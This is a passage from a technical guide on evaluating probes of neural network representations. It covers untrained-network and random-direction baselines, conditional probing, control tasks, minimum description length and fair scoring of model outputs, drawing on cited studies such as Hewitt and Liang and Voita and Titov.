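The last column is a weighted sum of the values the probe receives, and it equals XOR in all four cases. Almost any unit that is off for some of the four inputs and on for others would work in place of r, because it contributes the product of a and b, which a plain weighted sum can't form. Input baselines alone therefore can't show whether training matters, because a middle layer can beat a linear classifier on the input merely by being a wide nonlinear function of it. Reservoir computing, an older branch of machine learning, uses this effect deliberately by leaving a random recurrent network untrained and training only the classifier that reads it.

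An untrained network also mixes context into each word's vector. In an LSTM, the vector at each word depends on the words before it, whatever the weights are. In a transformer with the usual small random weights, each position attends almost evenly to all the tokens available to it, so each vector receives roughly the average of the others. This gives the probe a rough record of nearby words, which helps a good deal on tasks like part-of-speech tagging, since "run" after "the", for example, is probably a noun.

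The same issue arises outside language. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, on an 8 × 8 board. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. The labels were the four directions and "never". Because "never" is by far the most common label, they measured macro F1. A classifier that always predicts "never" can't score above 0.2 on this metric.

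Bush and colleagues trained their baseline probes on the raw board. Like the probes on the network, each baseline received either one square or a 3 × 3 block as input. The researchers used 3,000 games for training and 1,000 for testing, and trained each probe from five random starting points. The probes on the network did far better than the baselines, which the researchers take as evidence that the network represents its plans.

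However, the baseline gets less information than the probe even when both have the same view of the board. For one square, the baseline uses seven numbers that describe what stands on it. The probe uses the network's 32 activations at that square, and the network's convolutions have already carried information there from much of the board. A larger view improved the baseline considerably but hardly helped the probes, as one would expect if they already had the wider context. An untrained copy of the network would also pass information between squares, so it would be a more demanding baseline for the claim that the network has learned to plan. The study also has evidence besides the probes, because the researchers changed the activations and observed how the network then played.

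### How to build the untrained copy

Which weights to randomize depends on the question. Comparing the trained model with one whose weights are all random, including the word vectors, measures the effect of training as a whole. If the baseline keeps the trained word vectors and only its layers are random, the comparison measures what the trained layers add to a random mixture of those vectors. This second baseline is usually harder to beat. Studies of ELMo often used it, according to Kunz and Kuhlmann, and a later section covers a case in which such a network matched ELMo's second layer.

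Random weights can come from a fresh initialization, with the same distribution as before training, or from shuffling the numbers within each trained weight matrix. Fresh initialization is the standard choice, but its weights are often smaller than the trained ones, so the layers may change the input less and mix in less context. Shuffling is a useful second check because it keeps the trained values and changes only their positions. If a probe of the trained network beats a probe of the freshly initialized network but not one of the shuffled network, its advantage may come from the size of the weights rather than from anything the network has learned about the task.

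*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists further variants: random weights in only one block of layers, checkpoints from partway through training, and random rotations of the representation. Rotation is of little use for linear probes because a linear probe can undo any rotation, as the derivation above shows, and the usual penalty on squared weights doesn't change under rotation. Rotation is a sensible control for claims about single neurons. Partly trained checkpoints can show when during training a property becomes decodable.

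The paper takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. As an equivalent for language models, the paper runs 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights. A simple probe on the averaged activations predicts whether a sentence is positive or negative with better than chance accuracy, because the activations still carry information about the words. The paper considers this an easy example, since a correction for the number of tests would remove the result. It considers a case harder when the result is far above chance but no better than a random network's.

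It proposes testing a trained network against a whole population of random ones, and reports that for probing this removes some false discoveries and makes the remaining effects considerably smaller. The p-value is simple to compute. Build K random copies, train the probe on each, and count how many score at least as high as the trained network:

p = (1 + count) / (K + 1)

At least 19 random copies are needed to reach p = 0.05. Many studies use one or two, which may be enough when the gap is large. Zhang and Bowman's two untrained networks differed by at most 0.1 points on first-layer part-of-speech tagging, but by 1.1 points on supertags with 1% of the data. A one-point lead over a single random copy is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference.

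The probe should be tuned with the same procedure, candidate settings and validation data on the trained and untrained networks. The final settings can differ, because the best penalty for one representation may be poor for the other. Choosing a layer is also part of tuning, so a study that reports the best of 32 layers for the trained network should report the best of 32 for the untrained one.

### When the dataset hides the difference

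Probes score similarly on trained and untrained networks for many tasks, which led some researchers to doubt ordinary probes altogether. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, attribute much of this similarity to the test data. They examined 17 datasets in which a probe has to label a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases, and found that many test items also occur in the training data with only one label. A probe can get these items right by memorizing them, whatever network it reads.

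They removed such items from the test sets and compared BERT with a randomly initialized copy. The table gives accuracies for a probe with one hidden layer. The scores on all items are calculated from the relative drops they report.

| Task | All items: BERT | All items: random | Filtered: BERT | Filtered: random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech (OntoNotes) | 97.3 | 79.9 | 83.0 | 28.0 |
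| Names of people, places and so on (CoNLL) | 96.9 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 57.3 |
| Are two words grammatically linked? (EWT) | 83.7 | 76.2 | 79.3 | 72.7 |
| Does a pronoun refer to this noun? (DPR) | 60.4 | 50.2 | 59.9 | 49.7 |

For parts of speech, the gap grew from 17 points to 55, so memorization had been masking most of the benefit of training. With a linear probe, BERT scored 81.6% on the filtered items and the random copy scored 17.4%.

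The explanation doesn't cover every task. The gap didn't widen when the probe had to decide whether two words are linked, even though 42% of the test items could be answered from memory. Perhaps the untrained network still encodes how far apart two words are, and linked words tend to be close together. In the pronoun task, the filter made little difference, and RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, scored within two points of its randomly initialized copy.

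It is also unclear exactly what the filter removes. Ray Choudhury and Kalra report that 97% of the part-of-speech items in the Penn Treebank occur in the training data with only one label. If so, a lookup table should get about 97% right, but Zhang and Bowman's got 89.9%. Their restricted vocabulary could account for part of the difference. The filter may also be broader than its description, so the filtered scores are best treated as scores on items that are hard for a memorizing classifier. These items are still the right ones for measuring what a representation adds, and a study should report results on them alongside results on the full test set.

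### Neighbouring words as a rival explanation

When a probe does better on a trained network than on an untrained one, training has made the property easier to predict, but this doesn't show that the network represents the property itself. Zhang and Bowman argued that their trained networks do well because they learn grammar. Their evidence was that these networks preserved neighbouring words less well than untrained ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann questioned this argument by measuring how much information about neighbouring words the trained networks keep.

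Probes were trained to identify the words around a token from that token's vector alone, choosing from 8,282 words. With BERT's vectors, they identified the next word in 62.3% of cases (at layer 3) and the previous word in 51.2% (at layer 2). For words two positions away, the best accuracy was 24.2%. ELMo's best figures for the immediate neighbours were about 44%. These estimates are conservative because answering "walks" instead of "walked" counts as an error, although either word would do for most grammatical tasks.

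From this Kunz and Kuhlmann derive the context-only hypothesis, that the probe might use only the identity of the neighbouring words and work out the grammar itself. Comparison with an untrained network can't rule this out. The untrained network also contains the neighbouring words, but perhaps in a form that is harder to use, so the trained network could do better just by storing the same words in a more usable form. They conclude that none of the baselines in use can establish that a representation contains linguistic structure. They suggest a more modest reading, in which a representation has features that are more or less helpful for learning a task. This reading seems right when baselines are the only evidence, and "decodable" means no more than that.

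They also found a limit to the advice to use fewer training examples. On two tasks about grammatical links between words, they compared BERT's input layer with layer 6, which was the best layer given enough data. The input layer did better with up to about 1,000 examples for one task and 500 for the other. This need not contradict Zhang and Bowman's result, because the two studies used different baselines and different amounts of data. One percent of the Penn Treebank's training data is still about 9,500 words. BERT's input layer holds trained word vectors, which make a common word like "the" very easy to recognize, so a probe quickly learns the simple cases. In later layers the word's identity is mixed with its context, and the probe needs more examples to separate them.

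No single training size is therefore correct. It is better to train each probe on, say, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and all available examples, and to plot the curves for the network and its baselines together. If the network beats its baselines at only one training size, the lead reflects how quickly the probe learns more than what the layer contains.

### A random direction as a probe

A random-direction baseline is an untrained linear probe whose weights point in a random direction. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used one, with weights drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, to judge methods that search a model's activations for truth without labels. They asked whether each statement was true, appended "yes" or "no" to the question, and recorded the activations for both versions. They then subtracted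 each version's average, projected the difference between the two onto the probe's direction, and used the result as a truth score.

Finding a direction without labels doesn't determine which end means "true", so Canavan and colleagues chose whichever sign gives the higher AUC, both for the unsupervised methods and for the random direction. This raises the chance level slightly. With 100 true and 100 false statements, the AUC of uninformative scores has a standard deviation of about 0.04 around 0.5, and it averages about 0.53 after the better sign is chosen. The comparison is fair only if the baseline's sign is chosen the same way, as it is for the random direction, so a fixed chance level of 0.5 is too low.

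How well a random direction separates two classes depends on how the activations are distributed. Suppose the classes form round clouds in 4,096 dimensions, with centres four standard deviations apart. The best direction has an AUC of 0.998. A random direction typically captures about 1/√4096, or 1/64, of the distance between the centres, and its AUC is about 0.52. Real activations, however, vary much more along some directions than others, and if the property is responsible for most of that variation, almost any direction will separate the classes.

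A high score for random directions therefore means that the property is prominent in this dataset, and that finding it with an unsupervised method is not difficult. This is a concern because Canavan and colleagues found that most methods picked out the most prominent feature in the data even when the prompt specified a different one. On political claims, the speaker's leaning was more prominent than factual correctness. For a probe trained with labels, a random direction is usually very easy to beat, and the other baselines are more informative. A single random direction may score well by luck, so it is best to draw many and report the spread of their scores.

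### Conditional probing

All the comparisons so far subtract the baseline's score from the probe's. This can mislead when the baseline and the representation contain different parts of the information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt et al., 2021) gives the example of a representation that contains the part of speech only for words whose identity doesn't determine it.

For example, suppose every word in a text is a noun or a verb, in equal shares. For 80% of the words, the word alone determines which it is. The other 20% are words like "run" that are nouns half the time. The baseline B is the word's identity. The representation h encodes whether each ambiguous word is a noun or a verb and is blank for all other words.

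| Probe reads | Accuracy | Usable information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline B | 90% | 0.8 bits |
| Representation h | 60% | 0.2 bits |
| Both | 100% | 1 bit |

The ordinary comparison gives 60 − 90 = −30 points, or −0.6 bits. Someone who saw only this number would conclude that the layer is worse than useless, although it resolves exactly the cases in which context matters. Hewitt and colleagues call this difference baselined probing:

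Perf(h) − Perf(B)

Their alternative, conditional probing, lets the probe read both:

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

[B; h] is the baseline and representation vectors joined end to end, and [B; 0] is the baseline joined to a vector of zeros, so both inputs are the same size. In the example, the result is 100 − 90 = 10 points, or 0.2 bits. This measures what the representation adds to the baseline, without penalizing it for lacking what the baseline already provides.

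If Perf is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, the difference estimates conditional usable information, with V again the set of permitted probes:

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

With an ideal probe, this can't be negative, because the probe can give h a weight of zero. It also can't be smaller than the baselined difference, because the probe can give B a weight of zero instead. Real probes are trained on limited data, so they can violate both bounds by small amounts.

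Hewitt and colleagues applied both measures to ELMo, with its word vectors as the baseline. The figures are in bits:

| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
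| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

By the usual measure, layer 2 has 0.04 bits less part-of-speech information than layer 1. Half of that difference disappears when the probe can also read the word vectors, so the drop is partly due to layer 2 keeping less information about which word is in the input. In RoBERTa, which has twelve layers, part-of-speech information seems to fade towards the top, but the part-of-speech information that the word vectors lack persists much deeper into the network. The choice of measure made hardly any difference for named entities and sentiment.

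The same method works with other baselines. For harmful requests, one could append the text classifier's score to the model's activations and measure how much the activations add. The classifier's scores for the training prompts would have to come from held-out folds, because its scores on prompts it has already seen would look too reliable and the probe would rely on them too much. With an untrained network as B, the difference estimates how much the trained activations add beyond a random mixture of the same words.

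A conditional score near zero means that the layer adds almost nothing to the baseline for this kind of probe. A layer that contains a perfect copy of the baseline would get the same score, so studies should report the plain probe accuracy and the baseline's accuracy alongside the conditional score.

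## Control tasks and the capacity of the probe

A control task randomizes the labels and keeps the representation, unlike the floors in the previous section, which change the probe's input. It checks the probe's capacity, meaning how complicated a rule the probe can learn.

### How to build a control task

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks for properties of single words, such as part of speech. The tasks rely on word types, which are distinct words like "run", however often each occurs.

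1. List every word type in the training and test data.
2. Draw one random label for each type, using the distribution of the real labels in running text. If 13% of the words in the corpus are singular nouns, every type has a 13% chance of getting that tag.
3. Relabel the corpus, giving each occurrence of a type the same label whatever the context.
4. Train and test the same probe, with the same settings, on the same representations and the new labels.

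In the new corpus, "run" might always be labeled a preposition and "the" always a past-tense verb. Nothing about one word helps predict another's label, so the probe has to recognize each word from its vector and remember its label. If each occurrence of a word had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, and the task couldn't measure memorization.

Even perfect memory doesn't give 100%, because the probe can only guess the labels of words that it never saw in training. If s is the share of test words whose type occurs in the training data, and g is the accuracy of guessing on the rest, then

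ceiling = s + (1 − s)g

With s = 96% and g = 13%, the ceiling is 96.5%. Because s is a share of word occurrences, a probe that memorizes only the common words can get a high control score.

Some tasks need a different kind of random label. In dependency edge prediction, the probe picks the word that each word depends on, so the number of possible answers varies with sentence length. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always pick the word itself, the sentence's first word or its last word.

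### Selectivity of linear and larger probes

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo with 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe, with about 46,000 weights, had a selectivity of 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and over a million weights, had a selectivity of 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 points. The larger probe was only 0.1 points better at the real task but 21.6 points better at the control task, which requires memorization.

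They then tried several ways to limit the probes. One was dropout, which set a random 40% of the probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step. Another was a rank-10 linear probe, which reduced the vector to ten weighted sums and computed all 45 scores from those.

| Probe | Limit | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | None | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
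| Linear | Dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | None | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer | Dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A very small hidden layer made the probes more selective, and so did weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Training on fewer sentences helped the part-of-speech probes but made the dependency-edge probes much less accurate. Dropout, the most popular way to limit probes at the time, didn't consistently make the hidden-layer probes more selective, and stopping training early had little effect on the part-of-speech probes. Even the methods that worked did so only within a narrow range of settings, so finding a selective probe with a hidden layer requires some searching through settings.

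The results were different for dependency edges, where the counterpart of a linear probe is a bilinear probe. It scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their activations. Without any limits, its selectivity was 89.0 − 82.4 = 6.6 points. Dropout did help here, raising selectivity to 16.7 points. (The paper's text gives 16.7 for the probe without limits, but its results table lists that figure for the probe with dropout.) The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, a selectivity of −0.7 points. This control task assigns each word one of only three rules, rather than one of 45 tags, so the probe has less to memorize about each word. Selectivity figures are therefore comparable only within one task.

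Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorized its answers, but not that it did. Zhang and Bowman's lookup table, which gives each word its most common tag, reached 89.9% on the same corpus. Memorizing word types therefore can't explain an accuracy of 97.3%, and at least some of the seven-point difference must come from context. A control task tests only whether a probe can memorize single words, so a probe that memorizes combinations of neighbouring words, as in Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis, could still have high selectivity.

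Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of ten linear probes and ten probes with a hidden layer. The larger probes were better at telling nouns from adjectives. But they often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though the corpus labels it singular. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probes detect the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combine them. If so, the larger probes make a distinction that the representation may not.

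Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built the same kind of control task for parts of speech in six African languages, using a probe with 50 hidden units. For five of the languages, selectivity was positive at every layer of all seven models, but for Igbo some probes learned random tags better than real ones. Aduah and Meyer note that languages related to Igbo are rare in the models' training data.

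### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea of limiting the probe. They define probing as measuring the mutual information between a representation R and a label Y, and a probe's loss on held-out data gives a lower bound for it:

I(R; Y) ≥ H(Y) − loss

For English parts of speech, the entropy of the tags, H(Y), was 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the representation contains at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A better probe raises this lower bound towards the true value but, apart from sampling error, never above it. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the property, and the most accurate probe is always the best choice.

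They also object to how control tasks are built. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has one label everywhere, so the task lacks the ambiguity that makes real tagging depend on context. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table with no trained weights. Choosing probes for their selectivity also favours probes that memorize badly, although memorizing words is a large part of knowing a language.

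Their alternative is a control function, which changes the representation and keeps the real labels. The function c replaces each word's contextual vector with a fixed vector for that word. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

gain = I(R; Y) − I(c(R); Y)

In practice, the gain is the loss of a probe on the fixed vectors minus the loss of a probe on the contextual ones. This is the baselined comparison from the previous section, with the fixed word vectors as the baseline and the strongest available probe for each set of vectors. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes with random settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. When the label was the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's gain was positive in all eleven languages, from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 bits in English. BERT did worse on parts of speech, which depend less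 on context.

Pimentel and colleagues' argument holds if the claim is about the amount of information. But their own reasoning from the data-processing inequality implies that BERT's vectors always contain as much information as the sentence itself, so with perfect probes the gain would measure only how much context matters in the language. They accept this and recommend that future work study how easily information can be extracted, but they don't define ease. Any definition has to limit the probe or its training data, so researchers can't study ease if they always use the strongest probe.

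### Do the two controls agree?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. They start by splitting a probe's loss into three parts:

loss = H(Y) − I(R; Y) + KL

KL is the extra loss caused by the difference between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude, as Hewitt and Liang had, that a low loss can come either from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task. However, KL can't be negative, so even a perfect fit can't push the loss below H(Y) − I(R; Y). A probe may miss some of the information that R carries about Y but can't add to it, so the formula supports Pimentel and colleagues on this point.

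Next, they rewrite selectivity as a difference in loss and find that it estimates I(R; Y) with almost the same error as the gain. The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's task they aren't, because each label depends on the word and the representation identifies the word. That is why a linear probe can score 71% on it. If the representation identifies every word perfectly, the control labels leave no uncertainty, and the difference becomes

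control loss − real loss = KL(control) − KL(real) − H(Y | R)

This mostly measures how much harder the probe finds it to fit the control labels, which is a different quantity from the gain.

Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment doesn't show much agreement between selectivity and gain either. They trained probes on a multilingual BERT, using more than 10,000 combinations of probe settings, and ranked the combinations by each criterion. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call these correlations high because the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion correlated no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. It seems more natural to conclude that all these rankings agree very little, so it matters which criterion a study uses to choose its probe.

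### Control accuracy on an untrained GPT-2

If a control task measured only the probe's capacity, it should give about the same result on any representation. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2 (a 2019 language model) and on a copy of it with random weights. They used two ordinary probes and a third method, which trains a prefix (a series of vectors placed before the sentence) and reads the label from the model's next-token prediction. The table gives accuracies in percent for parts of speech.

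| Method | Trained: real | Trained: control | Random: real | Random: control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy was much lower on the random copy for all three methods. Control accuracy depends on how easily a particular probe can recognize words in a particular representation, and random weights don't always make this harder. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had slightly higher control accuracy on an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's word vectors (75.7%) than on ELMo's first layer (71.2%). A study that compares several representations should therefore run the control task on each of them.

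The table also ranks the methods in two contradictory ways. On the trained model, the prefix has the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points. On the random copy, it hardly beats guessing the most common tag, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it learns little by itself. But a prefix works through the model's own layers, so it may fail on the random copy because those layers do nothing useful, and Li and colleagues consider a similar explanation. The result on the random copy therefore doesn't show how much a prefix learns by itself when the layers are trained.

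### When every test word is new

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that control tasks don't apply to their study. They trained linear probes to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. No word appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Probes on the last token of the word were more than 80% accurate at most layers.

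Datta and colleagues are right that memorizing words can't help here. With s = 0 in the formula above, the ceiling of the control task is chance, so running it would add nothing. But new words can consist of familiar pieces. If a tokenizer splits both "kindness" and "darkness" before "ness", a probe that has memorized two s's for that last token gets both words right. Longer words also tend to contain more of any common letter. Datta and colleagues partly address this by also probing single tokens, with no token shared between the sets, and accuracy exceeded 90% in the early layers of one Qwen model. For whole words, a surface baseline that uses the word's length and last token would measure how much these shortcuts contribute.

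A control task can also assign a random count to every token in the vocabulary and label each word with the sum of its tokens' counts. A probe can then do well on new words only by memorizing the tokens' counts and adding them up.

### Minimum description length

A probe's accuracy on the full dataset doesn't measure how much effort it took to reach that accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. If both had a probe that gave the correct label a probability p, the sender could transmit that label in −log₂ p bits. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to communicate it.

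Online coding includes that cost without sending any weights. The sender and the receiver train identical probes, from the same random seed, on the labels sent so far:

1. Divide the n examples into blocks that end at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the data, and each of the ten later blocks roughly doubles the amount sent so far.
2. Send the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes.
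3. Train a probe on everything sent so far, and use its probabilities to encode the next block.
4. Repeat step 3 until all labels are sent.

The total is the online codelength:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations)

The sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. In the following invented example, a probe learns 1,000 yes-or-no labels from two representations, A and B.

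| Labels sent | Probe's training examples | Bits per label, A | Bits per label, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–100 | None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total bits | | 230 | 370 |

The probe ends up equally good on both, but B needs 140 more bits because the probe takes longer to learn from it. The codelength thus summarizes a learning curve, like the one recommended in the previous section, in a single number.

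Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. A kilobit here is 1,024 bits.

| ELMo representation | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Kilobits: real | Kilobits: control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |

On the first layer, the probe's accuracies on the real tags and the random control labels are less than six points apart, but the control labels take more than five times as many bits to encode. On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on the control labels, because they never depend on context and the real tags sometimes do. The real tags still have a much shorter code, because similar words tend to have similar vectors and the same tag, so the probe learns the real task from fewer examples.

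A second method, variational coding, directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. It gave a similar result for the first layer, with 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the control labels. Voita and Titov report that codelengths stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracies didn't, so there is less need to search for a selective probe. Online coding is easier to add to an existing study, since it only requires training the same probe ten times on growing amounts of data.

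Codelengths grow with the number of examples n and the number of classes K, and they depend on how the data is split into blocks. Compression, which is n log₂ K divided by the codelength, is better for comparing datasets. A short code, like a high accuracy, has to be compared with a baseline. ELMo's word vectors alone compress the tags by a factor of 29.5, and the first layer raises this to 53.1.

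### Properties of whole sentences

Hewitt and Liang's construction doesn't work for properties like the truth of a statement or the topic of an article, because each text usually occurs only once. Aduah and Meyer therefore used no control task for news topics and instead compared their probes with probes on an untrained LSTM.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, proposes a two-part control for probes of contamination, meaning that a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training. Such a probe is used to separate suspect questions from questions the model can't have seen, but it may succeed simply because the two sets differ in style or subject. The same problem arises when true and false statements differ in wording.

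The first part replaces the labels with random ones and reruns the whole procedure, including refitting the probe and, if the study picks the best layer, picking it again. Because the test texts are new, the score should be at chance whatever the probe's capacity. A higher score means that information is leaking from the test data, for example through the rescaling of the activations.

For the second part, the experimenter builds the strongest possible classifier from surface differences. Braun combines four kinds of features: averaged layer-0 activations, character sequences, simple counts such as length and the share of digits, and the probabilities that an independent language model assigns to the text. The classifier has the same form as the probe and uses the same data splits.

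Subtracting this classifier's accuracy from the probe's and counting any positive difference as a finding often gives false alarms when surface features far outnumber activations. Braun tested this on simulated activations without any contamination, where a sound test should give a false alarm about 5% of the time. The false-alarm rate was 3% with 96 surface features, as many as there were activations, but it rose to 53% with 400 features and 99% with 1,200. The extra features made the surface classifier harder to fit, so its accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and the probe appeared to detect something beyond the surface features. Real character features often number in the thousands, so the same problem can easily arise in practice.

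One precaution is to compress the surface features to the same number of dimensions as the activations and tune both classifiers equally well. Another is to run a placebo comparison. For a truth probe, one can divide only the true statements into two groups that differ in wording about as much as the true and false ones do, and run the same analysis. Any advantage the probe then has over the surface classifier has nothing to do with truth. Braun uses a related placebo to correct a test that compares layers with one another, in which the surface classifier's score cancels out. On real models, however, the correction varied more from one random split to another than the test result did under shuffled labels. Including this variation raised the study's only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Researchers should therefore repeat a placebo over many splits and report the spread.

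Sentences sometimes share something that a probe can memorize. For example, if a dataset contains several statements about each city, a probe might learn which cities usually appear in true statements. The experimenter can then give all statements about a city the same randomly chosen label, or keep them all on the same side of the train-test split.

### Choosing a probe for the claim

Limiting a probe to linear functions doesn't always make its capacity small. With 4,096 activations and 1,000 training statements, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of the training set perfectly, so its training accuracy means nothing. The right capacity depends on what the study wants to claim:

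| Claim | Probe | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A weighted sum of the activations predicts the property | Linear | Control task for words, Braun's two-part control for sentences |
| The layer has little information about the property | The strongest available, at several token positions | Majority class |
| The layer adds information to the words | The strongest available on both sides | Word vectors, through the gain or conditional probing |
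| Training made the property easier to learn | Any fixed kind of probe, scored by codelength | The same code on an untrained network |

A claim that a representation lacks some information needs the strongest probe, because a weak one can fail even when the information is there. In *Reasoning Theater*, a linear probe performed close to chance where an attention probe reached 88%. A very strong probe is less useful for a claim that information is easy to extract, since with enough data it does well on almost any representation that preserves the input.

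Maximizing selectivity alone is a poor way to choose a probe. On dependency edges, Hewitt and Liang's most selective probe was the bilinear one with dropout, which reached 90.4% accuracy. A probe with two hidden layers reached 94.7%, but its selectivity was only 1.3 points. Reporting only the bilinear probe would miss at least four points' worth of information in the layer, while reporting only the larger one would reveal little about how easy that information is to read. It is better to report real and control accuracy for a range of probe sizes. If the study needs a single probe, it can use the smallest one whose validation accuracy is within, say, half a point of the best, as long as that margin is fixed before anyone looks at the test data. For parts of speech, this rule selects the rank-10 linear probe, which has about 1% as many weights as the probe with 1,000 hidden units.

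## Scoring the whole model on equal terms

Floors and control tasks help interpret a probe's accuracy on its own. Claiming that a model contains information its answers don't show also requires a score for the whole model. That score has to come from a fair reading of the output and account for the labelled examples that only the probe received.

### Five ways to read an answer

Free text is the weakest way to score the whole model. The model writes an answer, and a script or a human grader decides whether it is right. A refusal or an unexpected format then counts as an error, even if the activations contain the right answer.

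A forced choice removes the format problem. The experimenter compares the logits of the allowed answers, such as "Yes" and "No", at the position where the answer starts, and takes the answer with the higher logit. If the allowed answers are whole sentences, the experimenter compares their likelihoods instead. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* because models often refused to classify risky prompts. They computed each model's log-likelihoods for two continuations, one rating the prompt as high-stakes and one as low-stakes, and turned them into a probability with softmax.

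A forced choice still discards how far apart the two logits are. The output margin keeps this information:

m = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

A probe also produces a continuous score, so the natural comparison is between the margin's AUC and the probe's AUC. If the study reports accuracy, the margin needs a threshold. A linear probe learns its threshold from the training data through the constant b, while a forced choice always uses zero. Fitting one threshold to the margin on the probe's training examples gives the model the same advantage.

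For open questions, the experimenter can show the model a proposed answer and ask whether it is true. Restricted to the two allowed words, the model's probability of "Yes" is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

This puts the cases in the same order as m, so the AUC is the same. But the model now judges an answer that is already in the text, as a truth probe does, instead of having to find the answer itself. The *Inside-Out* study in the next section includes this reading. The probability of the answer's text is a poorer substitute because it penalizes longer answers. An answer of five tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a total probability of about 0.33, which is lower than that of a one-token answer with a probability of 0.5.

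Asking the model whether a proposed answer is correct is usually the fairest of these readings to compare with a truth probe. Some models judge answers badly, though, so it is worth running several readings and reporting them all.

### Eight cases with a misplaced threshold

In this constructed example, a model judges eight statements, four of them true:

| Statement | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 2.9 |
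| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 4.1 | Yes | Yes |
| True | 3.8 | Yes | Yes |
| True | 3.5 | Yes | Yes |
| True | 3.2 | Yes | Yes |
| False | 2.6 | Yes | No |
| False | 2.1 | Yes | No |
| False | 1.7 | Yes | No |
| False | 0.9 | Yes | No |

Every margin is above zero, so the model always answers "Yes" and its accuracy is 50%. But the true statement has the higher margin in all 16 true-false pairs, so the AUC is 1.0. Raising the threshold from zero to 2.9 increases the accuracy to 100% without changing the model.

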